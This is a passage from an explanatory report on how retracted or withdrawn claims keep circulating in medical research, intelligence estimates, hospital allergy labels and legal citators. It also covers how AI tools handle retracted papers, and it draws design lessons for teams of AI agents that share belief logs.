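4. send the new status in machine-readable form to the databases and archives that received the paper;
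5. where feasible, inform those responsible for work that relies heavily on the paper, such as a review that includes its data.

The paper normally stays available under its new label. Publishers remove the text only in rare cases, for example when a court orders it or the content endangers someone's privacy. Like the deletion record in a shared store, the labelled paper lets anyone with an old copy see that its status has changed.

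Only the fifth recommendation would repair later work, and it has the least force. NISO leaves the response to whoever is responsible for that work, and a publisher may not know where related material is. The reason for a retraction may also go unreported, because a publisher may need a university's consent to report a finding of misconduct.

### How many, and how long they take

The Retraction Watch database collects retractions from all fields and held over 63,000 in February 2026 (Retraction Watch, 2026). Crossref, which registers identifiers for papers, distributes it. In Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026), the researcher Anton Sokolov estimates that journals now retract about two papers per 1,000 each year. He regards this rate as a measure of how much journals are cleaning up, since nobody knows how many bad papers remain.

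The number of retractions depends heavily on when publishers look for problems. A chart in *The Scientist* shows that retractions in health and basic life sciences jumped to almost 8,000 in 2023. The journal *Heliyon* retracted 620 articles in 2025, up from 24 the year before, according to RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report*. An internal audit preceded the increase.

The delay from publication to retraction varies widely. For the trials studied by Xu and colleagues, the median was 21.3 months, but a quarter took more than seven years. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research* reports a median of 1.6 years for 108 papers, with a maximum of 17.3 years. Both medians leave out flawed papers that journals have yet to retract, so the typical flawed paper probably goes unretracted for longer. Part of the delay comes after someone finds the flaw. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that journals take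 a median of 22.1 months to publish a first correction after someone submits a concern.

Journals can retract a paper even if its claims are true. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tallied the reasons given for about 12,650 retractions, some of which had more than one. Errors or unreliable results were cited in 27%, and paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated papers) or manipulated peer review in 22%. Plagiarism was cited in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%, and a paper retracted for either reason may still report accurate results.

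### Citations after the retraction

Scientists keep citing retracted papers, usually without mentioning the retraction. The largest study of how they do so, *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022), searched two million open-access articles for passages citing any of 7,813 retracted papers in the biomedical index PubMed. Of 13,252 passages published after the calendar year of the retraction, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged it. In other respects, scientists cited the papers much as they had before the retraction.

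Newer studies also find that papers continue to be cited after they are retracted. Gracia drew a random sample of papers retracted at least two years earlier and found that 212 of 397 (53%) had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. The median was one such late citation, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* found that 47.2% of all citations to retracted nursing papers came at least a year after the retraction.

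Citing a paper after its retraction isn't necessarily harmful, since an author may mention it only as background. Gracia tried to measure how many citing papers used the retracted results, but publishers' websites blocked access to much of the text, and the attempt failed its own quality check. Of the 24 citations Gracia could confirm, 15 relied on the results and none mentioned the retraction.

Retractions are much more effective when they are widely publicized. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* that linked a childhood vaccine to autism. The journal retracted it in part in 2004 and in full in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* reports that 38.2% of the works citing it from 2005 to 2010 noted the partial retraction. From 2011 to 2018, 71.7% noted one of the two retractions, and in 2018 alone 54 of 61 did. *Are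 Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compared retracted papers with similar unretracted papers and found that the most cited retracted papers lost the most citations and attracted more attention when they were retracted. An obscure error may therefore be harder to withdraw than a famous one, because fewer people hear that it was wrong.

Retracted findings sometimes spread through papers that don't cite the retracted paper. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of one retracted paper and 35 later papers that had described its methods or results. Those 35 had received 161 citations. In 23 of these, the citing paper relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. These papers are like b2, "no extra cooling is needed", which depends on the unit of the readings but doesn't mention it.

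### What retracted trials do to medical reviews

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a medical question and often combines their results statistically in a meta-analysis. Doctors' associations then use reviews to write treatment guidelines. Retracted trials can therefore reach medical practice by a short, traceable route, which Xu and colleagues followed in their VITALITY project.

They searched the citations to their 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included data from at least one. Only 312 of the trials were included in a review, but they affected 4,095 meta-analyses. Three researchers tried to reproduce the original result of each meta-analysis, succeeded for 3,902, and recalculated those without the retracted trials.

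| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect reversed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

One of the affected reviews compared letrozole and clomiphene, two drugs that stimulate ovulation. In four trials combined, women on letrozole developed an average of 0.40 fewer dominant follicles than women on clomiphene, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without the one retracted trial, they developed 0.20 more, and the difference became significant. A 2019 Canadian guideline that drew on this review advised against offering letrozole's class of drug alone for unexplained infertility. That advice may still be right, since follicle counts are only one outcome, but part of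 the evidence for it has changed.

Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from the 68 most seriously affected reviews. They didn't check whether any recommendation was wrong or whether patients were harmed.

The recalculation measures how much each conclusion depended on the retracted trials, so the percentages in the table also don't show how false those trials were. Removing a sound trial would change some results too, especially in a meta-analysis with few trials. The effect reversed about as often when the retracted trials had no known data problem (8.0%) as when they did (8.5%). For most conclusions, removing the retracted trials didn't change the direction or significance of the result.

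Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38.3%) appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. Checking the reference list just before publication would have caught many of these. The other 523 appeared before any of their trials were retracted, so only a later update could correct them. Such updates are rare. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

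### A claim that citation turned into fact

Retraction can't help when no single paper is at fault. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscles produce and are injured by beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg mapped 242 papers on the belief and the 675 citations connecting them.

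Authors mostly cited the experiments that favoured the belief and neglected those that weakened it. Many papers that passed it on contained no data about it, and some authors cited a hypothesis as established fact. The belief would therefore have looked secure to anyone who counted papers rather than experiments, even though the unfavourable experiments showed that it was in dispute. Agents can turn a hypothesis into a fact within hours, for example by changing "may be in Fahrenheit" to "is in Fahrenheit" while summarising one another's notes.

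### The chromosome that was never there

Human cells normally have 46 chromosomes, but for more than thirty years biologists believed that they had 48. No retraction corrected them.

*History and evolution of cytogenetics* recounts how biologists came to believe that humans have 48 chromosomes. Chromosomes were hard to study in slices of tissue, and late nineteenth-century estimates ranged from 16 to 38. In 1921 Theophilus Painter identified the Y chromosome, which an earlier researcher had missed, and concluded that both sexes had 48 chromosomes. In 1923 he noted that his best cells showed only 46, but he kept the figure of 48. At least 40 studies confirmed it over the next 33 years.

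One of the last confirmations that humans have 48 chromosomes came from Tao-Chiuh Hsu in 1952. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* reports that he counted 48 in all four of his skin cells and in 91 of 124 spleen cells. He counted the correct number, 46, in only 11 of the spleen cells. During the same work, Hsu discovered by accident that a hypotonic solution, which is more dilute than the cell's contents, spreads the chromosomes apart and makes them easier to see. This technique later helped overturn the count of 48.

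In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan counted 46 human chromosomes. *The reversal of human phylogeny* explains that they used cells grown in culture, treated them with colchicine (a drug that shortens the chromosomes and stops cells in the middle of dividing), and swelled them in a hypotonic solution.

The error lasted because chromosomes overlapped in poor preparations, which left room for judgement. Biologists also knew which number to expect, and this probably influenced how they counted doubtful cells. If the same difficulties and expectations affected most of the 40 confirmations, they were much weaker evidence than 40 independent counts. The result from Painter's best cells didn't fit, which was a warning sign, but he had no clearly better method to check it. A clearer measurement ended the error, whereas another careful count on the old kind of slide might only have repeated it.

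### AI tools that rely on retracted papers

Agents that search the scientific literature can use retracted findings in their own work. Most published tests of this problem cover chatbots and search tools from 2025, and the tests show that these tools often treat a retracted paper like any other.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. The researchers chose 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited of all retracted papers. For each one, they asked every tool for an overview of the paper's topic, relevant articles and a summary, then whether and why the journal had retracted it. The table shows how many of the 15 papers each tool handled correctly on all five questions, and how many it included in its answers about the topic without a warning.

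| Tool | All five answers correct | Included without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools at the bottom are the ones sold for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools may depend on databases that their makers don't update often enough. The scoring was strict, since it counted "heavily criticized" as a wrong answer when the paper was retracted. But a tool that failed to find a paper avoided an error in the last column.

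*AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-4o based 74 of 93 answers about stem cells on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek only one. But ChatGPT was also the best of the three at identifying the article behind a question, so DeepSeek's low figure may be due more to weak retrieval than to caution.

Without a web search, models seldom identify withdrawn papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers. The models wrongly described 82% to 88% of these papers as not retracted. All three made this mistake on 125 papers, compared with about 98 expected if their errors were independent, so asking a second model adds little. The models falsely claimed a retraction in only 28 of nearly 49,000 answers about sound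 papers.

One reason may be the training data. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

Models do much better when they are shown a text's status. In a separate test, Gracia showed five models 59 passages from European Union laws, each paired with its official correction, and asked which version applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected text 53% of the time. When each version was dated and labeled as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly in 99% to 100% of cases, and the smallest in 65%. The labels came close to stating the answer, as a good retraction notice should. Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools of this kind.

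Newer products haven't solved the problem. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for a trustworthy article on how a protein called TIGIT regulates the immune response (*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, 2026). ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper that the journal had retracted in 2024 for falsified data. This is one anecdote, and results vary between tools. When the librarian Aaron Tay tried one well-publicised retracted paper on several of them, some flagged the retraction and others summarised the paper without a warning (*How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*).

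*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research systems on this. If a system's report supports its claims with c citations, and u of them are to retracted papers without a warning, the score is

1 − u / max(1, c).

A report with 40 supporting citations would score 0.95 if two of the cited papers had been retracted and the report didn't say so. Retractions are so rare that a system citing broadly may score about 0.998 without checking anything, so the test is informative only on topics where retracted papers are common.

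### How far the comparison with agents goes

Journals and agent teams have nearly opposite strengths.

| | Journals | A team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| What they withdraw | A whole paper | A single claim, if the log keeps claims separate |
| Links to later work | Public reference lists | Whatever the log recorded, often with gaps |
| Who repairs later work | Its authors and editors, if they choose to | Any agent the team assigns |
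| Time to act on a known error | Often more than a year | Potentially minutes |
| Copies out of reach | Downloads, preprints, training data | Fewer, mainly messages and files sent outside the team |
| Independent checks | Laboratories with other methods and instruments | Often the same model reading the same documents |

If the temperature team followed the journals' procedure, an agent would label b0, the belief that the readings are in Fahrenheit, "RETRACTED:" and link it to a notice about the thermometer reading. That agent might tell agent D, which edited the alarm file, and D would then decide whether to do anything. The alarm could stay at 122 °C for months even if every agent followed the procedure correctly. A team can do better by requiring the repair and assigning it to a named agent.

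The two failures in VITALITY show why a team needs to check new conclusions against its withdrawn claims and, whenever it withdraws a claim, to search its log for older conclusions that relied on it. Journals have the reference lists to do both but seldom use them this way.

A citation shows that an author mentioned a paper, but usually not whether the conclusion would hold without it, so even a perfect set of citations would not be a dependency graph. Xu and colleagues could test this because a meta-analysis is a calculation that others can repeat with one input removed. Most scientific arguments, and most of what agents write in free text, are harder to rerun.

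A retraction can damage a scientist's career, so journals have good reason to investigate slowly and hear the author's side. Unlike a scientist, an agent has no career to protect, so its team can suspend a disputed note at once and reinstate it an hour later if the objection fails.

Science can also leave a question open for years while laboratories disagree, but the alarm file must contain one number today. Biologists had more than three decades to invent a better way to count chromosomes. A team with a two-week project can't wait for an outsider to bring a new method, so it has to arrange an independent measurement in advance.

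## How organisations recall a belief already in use

Journals mostly rely on readers to notice a retraction. Intelligence services, hospitals and legal publishers are better placed to withdraw a claim, because they run the databases where people look it up. Even there, withdrawn claims have stayed in use for months or returned after somebody removed them.

### A known fabricator in a national estimate

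In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. It concluded that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no biological weapons, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to explain the error, and its 2005 *Case Study* describes how the agencies used their sources.

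The estimate included a claim that Iraq could make biological agents in mobile facilities. One source for this claim was a man put forward by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Defense HUMINT, the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that handles human sources, first questioned him in February 2002 and circulated one report. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service soon judged that he had made up his story, and in May Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice. Yet analysts were using his report again by July. It went into the October estimate and into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003, nine months after the notice.

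The notice failed because it was a separate document. Defense HUMINT neither recalled the report nor attached the notice to it, so the report looked unchanged to anyone who opened it. An analyst had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from this source, which was not always obvious from the text. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check Powell's speech, but did not realise that the claim under discussion came from the fabricator.

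Recalling this one report would hardly have changed the estimate. The commission judged that sources linked to the Iraqi National Congress had a negligible effect on the overall assessment, because the claim about mobile facilities came mainly from another source, code-named Curveball.

### Why the recall of Curveball took so long

Curveball was an Iraqi whose account reached the United States through a foreign intelligence service, which refused to let American officers question him. He supplied about 100 reports on the mobile facilities, while three other sources, including the fabricator, supplied one each. The estimate attributed the claim to multiple sources, which hid how much of it came from one person.

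Reasons for doubt emerged as early as 2001, when two foreign services pointed out that images of one site showed a wall across the route the trucks supposedly took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In December 2002 a CIA operations officer argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that his account was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, and the analyst's view prevailed. The commission found no evidence that CIA leaders passed these doubts on to Powell.

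Checks that didn't depend on Curveball's word exposed him. In 2003 CIA analysts learned that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said his office began the secret programme. His family said he was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 people, and travel records later confirmed this. By the end of October 2003 the analysts had reported that his story was false. The CIA didn't recall his reports until May 2004, two months after its officers finally questioned him. Managers wanted to let the search for weapons finish first, and some analysts still defended him. Analysts also told the commission that managers worried about how an admission would look.

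Other judgements already depended on Curveball's reports. A senior chemical weapons analyst said that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq had little of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. A recall notice about biological weapons trucks would not lead a reader to that judgement about chemical weapons. The agencies also had no system for tracking which papers and briefings relied on which reports, so nobody could list what needed correcting.

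Corrections also failed to reach people who had received the original claims. In the overview of its report, the WMD Commission criticises daily briefings that repeated a few sources until they looked like many. In some cases the agencies told policymakers about evidence of weapons but not about later doubts. Foreign intelligence services exchanged reports without naming the sources, so several services could rely on the same source and appear to confirm one another.

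### What the commission recommended

Two of the WMD Commission's recommendations deal with recall. The first is that analysts should cite sources for all their judgements, with links to the underlying reports where security allows. The second is that agencies should store these sourced versions, so that when somebody retracts or downgrades a report, a flag appears in the report and in every analysis that cites it. The Commission noted that such tracking had existed in other fields for decades, for example in the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw.

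By 2005 Defense HUMINT had begun to reissue fabricators' reports with the notice attached. This warns anyone who later reads a reissued report, but not someone reading an older paper that relied on it, so the commission wanted flags on both.

A recall system helps only once somebody has decided that a source is false. The commission traced the error primarily to a strong assumption that Iraq had weapons, which led analysts to accept weak evidence and explain away contrary evidence. Better flags would have removed the known fabricator from the estimate but would not have made anyone question Curveball sooner.

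### Penicillin allergies that most patients don't have

Hospital records often list a penicillin allergy. *Prolonged versus single dose in penicillin oral challenge testing* cites estimates that about 10% of hospital patients in Australia and Montreal have this label, and 5% in Denmark. These patients are more likely to get an unsuitable antibiotic and to pick up a resistant infection. Patients and doctors both believe the label, yet fewer than 5% of people with it are truly allergic, according to Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of a Clinical Decision Rule to Enable Direct Oral Challenge*.

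The usual way to check a penicillin allergy label is a skin test followed by an oral challenge, in which the patient takes penicillin under supervision. Skin tests require specialists, so the randomised PALACE trial tested whether low-risk patients could safely skip them. One of the 187 patients who went straight to the oral challenge had an allergic reaction within an hour, as did one of the 190 who had the skin test first. Nobody had a serious adverse event. The trial included only people with a low score on PEN-FAST, a rule for estimating risk from a patient's history, so the result doesn't extend to everyone with a label.

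Researchers have since begun to test patients with worse histories. *Amoxicillin Direct Oral Challenge in Hospitalized Patients With High-Risk Allergic Reactions* studied people at risk of breathing difficulties, more than half of whom reported a past severe reaction. It concludes that a direct challenge appears reasonably safe once ten years have passed since that reaction.

Showing that a penicillin allergy label is wrong is often easier than getting the patient to a test. *Outpatient penicillin allergy de-labeling in primary care* describes two clinics that sent messages to 1,284 patients with a label. Of the 87 who completed a test, 84 (96.6%) were not allergic, but the campaign removed only 110 labels. Programmes that work with patients directly remove a larger share of labels. A systematic review, *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling*,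 reports 5,017 removals among 6,269 patients (80%) in 42 studies. The share who could tolerate penicillin is probably higher, because the 6,269 include patients who did not complete a test.

### How a removed label returns

*Penicillin allergy reinstatement in a cohort of patients previously delabeled* (Monday, Goteti and colleagues, 2022) reports on 81 patients followed for 8 to 16 months after a specialist nurse removed their penicillin allergy labels. The label came back in 19 cases (23%), after a median of 94 days. Only one of these patients had had a new reaction. Eighteen of the 19 new entries did not mention the earlier assessment. The restored label then appeared in a median of 17 further notes per patient.

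Nurses and medical assistants made 90% of these entries. Probably, a patient who has reported the allergy for years mentions it again in ordinary conversation, and a member of staff writes it down. Labels returned more often when the nurse had removed them based on the patient's history, without a skin test and oral challenge. Monday and colleagues suggest that patients who have been tested may be less likely to keep reporting the allergy.

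The PALACE patients fit this explanation, since all of them had taken penicillin. Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues telephoned 351 of them six months later for *Risk of Self-Reported Penicillin Allergy Despite Removal of Penicillin Allergy Label* (2024). Only 23 (6.6%) still called themselves allergic, and 18 of those had reported some adverse event during or after the trial. But 34 patients (9.7%) were avoiding penicillin, so some avoided it without believing they were allergic. The researchers did not check medical records, where allergy labels may have returned without the patients' knowledge.

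A label can also remain in a record that the correction never reached. Some patients in the primary-care campaign had already had allergy tests elsewhere, but nobody had updated their labels. Hospitals usually report a removal by letter, which may not be enough. In *Penicillin allergy delabeling in a German University Hospital*, 13 family doctors answered a questionnaire eight months later. Five said they had received no discharge letter, and five said the letter did not mention the removal. The researchers confirmed such an omission in only one hospital record, so most of the other letters were probably lost or not read.

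Ten of the 13 practices recorded the patient as not allergic, but nine of those ten doctors had never known about the allergy label. A record without the label is therefore poor evidence that a correction arrived, and the same would be true of an agent that had never read the withdrawn claim.

Labels return less often at some hospitals. *Rising to the Challenge* reports one inappropriate return among 53 patients at a US veterans' hospital. Restoring a label is also sometimes correct. *PEN-DEL* describes a patient who passed the oral challenge but developed a widespread rash about a week later. The hospital restored the label, recorded what had happened and told the family doctor and the pharmacy. A ban on re-entering the label would have put this patient at risk. A better rule is to require new evidence, such as this patient's rash. Most of the patients studied by Monday and colleagues had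 no new evidence.

### Flags on overruled decisions

In common-law countries such as the United States, judges follow earlier decisions, so a lawyer has to know whether a later court has overruled or narrowed a case. The text of the old decision doesn't change, so commercial services called citators keep track, mainly Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. Their editors read later decisions, classify how each one treats the earlier case, and attach a coloured flag to that earlier case. The commission on Iraq held up this kind of system as a model.

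In 2018, Paul Hellyer tested all three services, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. He took 357 pairs of cases in which at least one service had marked the later decision as negative about the earlier one, then read the opinions to see which services were right. Only 53 pairs (15%) were marked negative by all three. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, called the results distressing.

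The 15% makes the services look less consistent than they are, because the sample excludes all the pairs that none of them flagged. It also excludes any negative treatment that all three missed, so the true error rates may be higher. Many of the errors would do little harm. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reused 239 of Hellyer's pairs. In 156 of them, the later court had only limited the earlier decision or found that it didn't fit the new facts, while in 30 a court had invalidated it.

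Mistakes about overruled cases are more dangerous. The US Supreme Court had overruled four cases in Hellyer's sample. Each service gave at least one of them a milder label, and one service did so for three. Hellyer also showed how such a mistake can carry over into the labels on other cases.

Demir and Canbaz tested four language models on the editors' job. The models read the paragraphs that discussed the earlier case and sorted the treatment into one of five groups. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 79.1% of the time, but a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored about 65%. Gemini correctly identified 21 of the 30 invalidated decisions. Newer models may well do better.

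A team of agents faces a similar problem when a model updates the status of log entries. The model has to recognise that "the document is out of date" defeats b0 (the readings are in Fahrenheit), while "the document doesn't cover sensor 4" only restricts it to the other sensors.

### What a recall needs, and what agent experiments have tested

| | Fabricated report | Penicillin label | Overruled decision |
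|---|---|---|---|
| Is the withdrawal attached to the original? | No, the notice was a separate document | Often not visibly, since new entries rarely mention the test | Yes, if the editors classify it correctly |
| Does it reach people who already use the claim? | Not reliably, and nobody could list the papers affected | By letter, which may go unread | Mainly when a lawyer looks up the case again |
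| What stops an old copy? | Analysts' memory of the notice | Very little, since staff can enter the label again | The flag, but only for readers who check the service |

A recall needs three protections because each helps different people. A flag on the original helps anyone who opens it later. People who have already read it and have no reason to reopen it need a message. Neither helps a newcomer who gets the claim from a patient, a colleague or an old file, so the system also has to compare new entries with withdrawn ones.

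Experiments on language models support attaching the withdrawal to the claim itself. Gracia's models chose the corrected version of a law far more often when each text carried a label. Nakayashiki's agents rarely looked up the record that withdrew a warning, like the analysts who reused the fabricator's report, but they nearly always followed the record once they saw it. Both experiments tested models or agents working alone, so they don't show what happens when a team passes on a claim without its label.

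Yu and colleagues sent a correction to every agent, which reduced belief in the false claim but did not end it. They did not test sending the correction only to the agents that a log lists as readers, which would interrupt fewer agents but miss any reader the log omitted.

Protection against old copies has the least support from experiments on agents. Deletion records are proven for databases, but not yet for notes that agents have reworded. Yu and colleagues measured acceptance only at the end of the rounds that followed their correction, so their figures can't show how many agents dropped the claim and later accepted it again.

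Old copies can also come back from outside the team. If agent E told the supplier that the machine ran at 21 °C, the supplier might repeat the figure in its reply on day 9. A new agent could then log the reply as independent confirmation, much as the intelligence services confirmed one another's reports.

The study by Monday and colleagues would be a good model for an experiment on this. Researchers could withdraw a set of beliefs from a working team, then record which ones returned, who entered them and whether the new entry mentioned the withdrawal. The experiment would have to run long enough to catch late returns. Half of the penicillin labels that returned did so after more than three months, so a shorter study would have counted them as gone for good.
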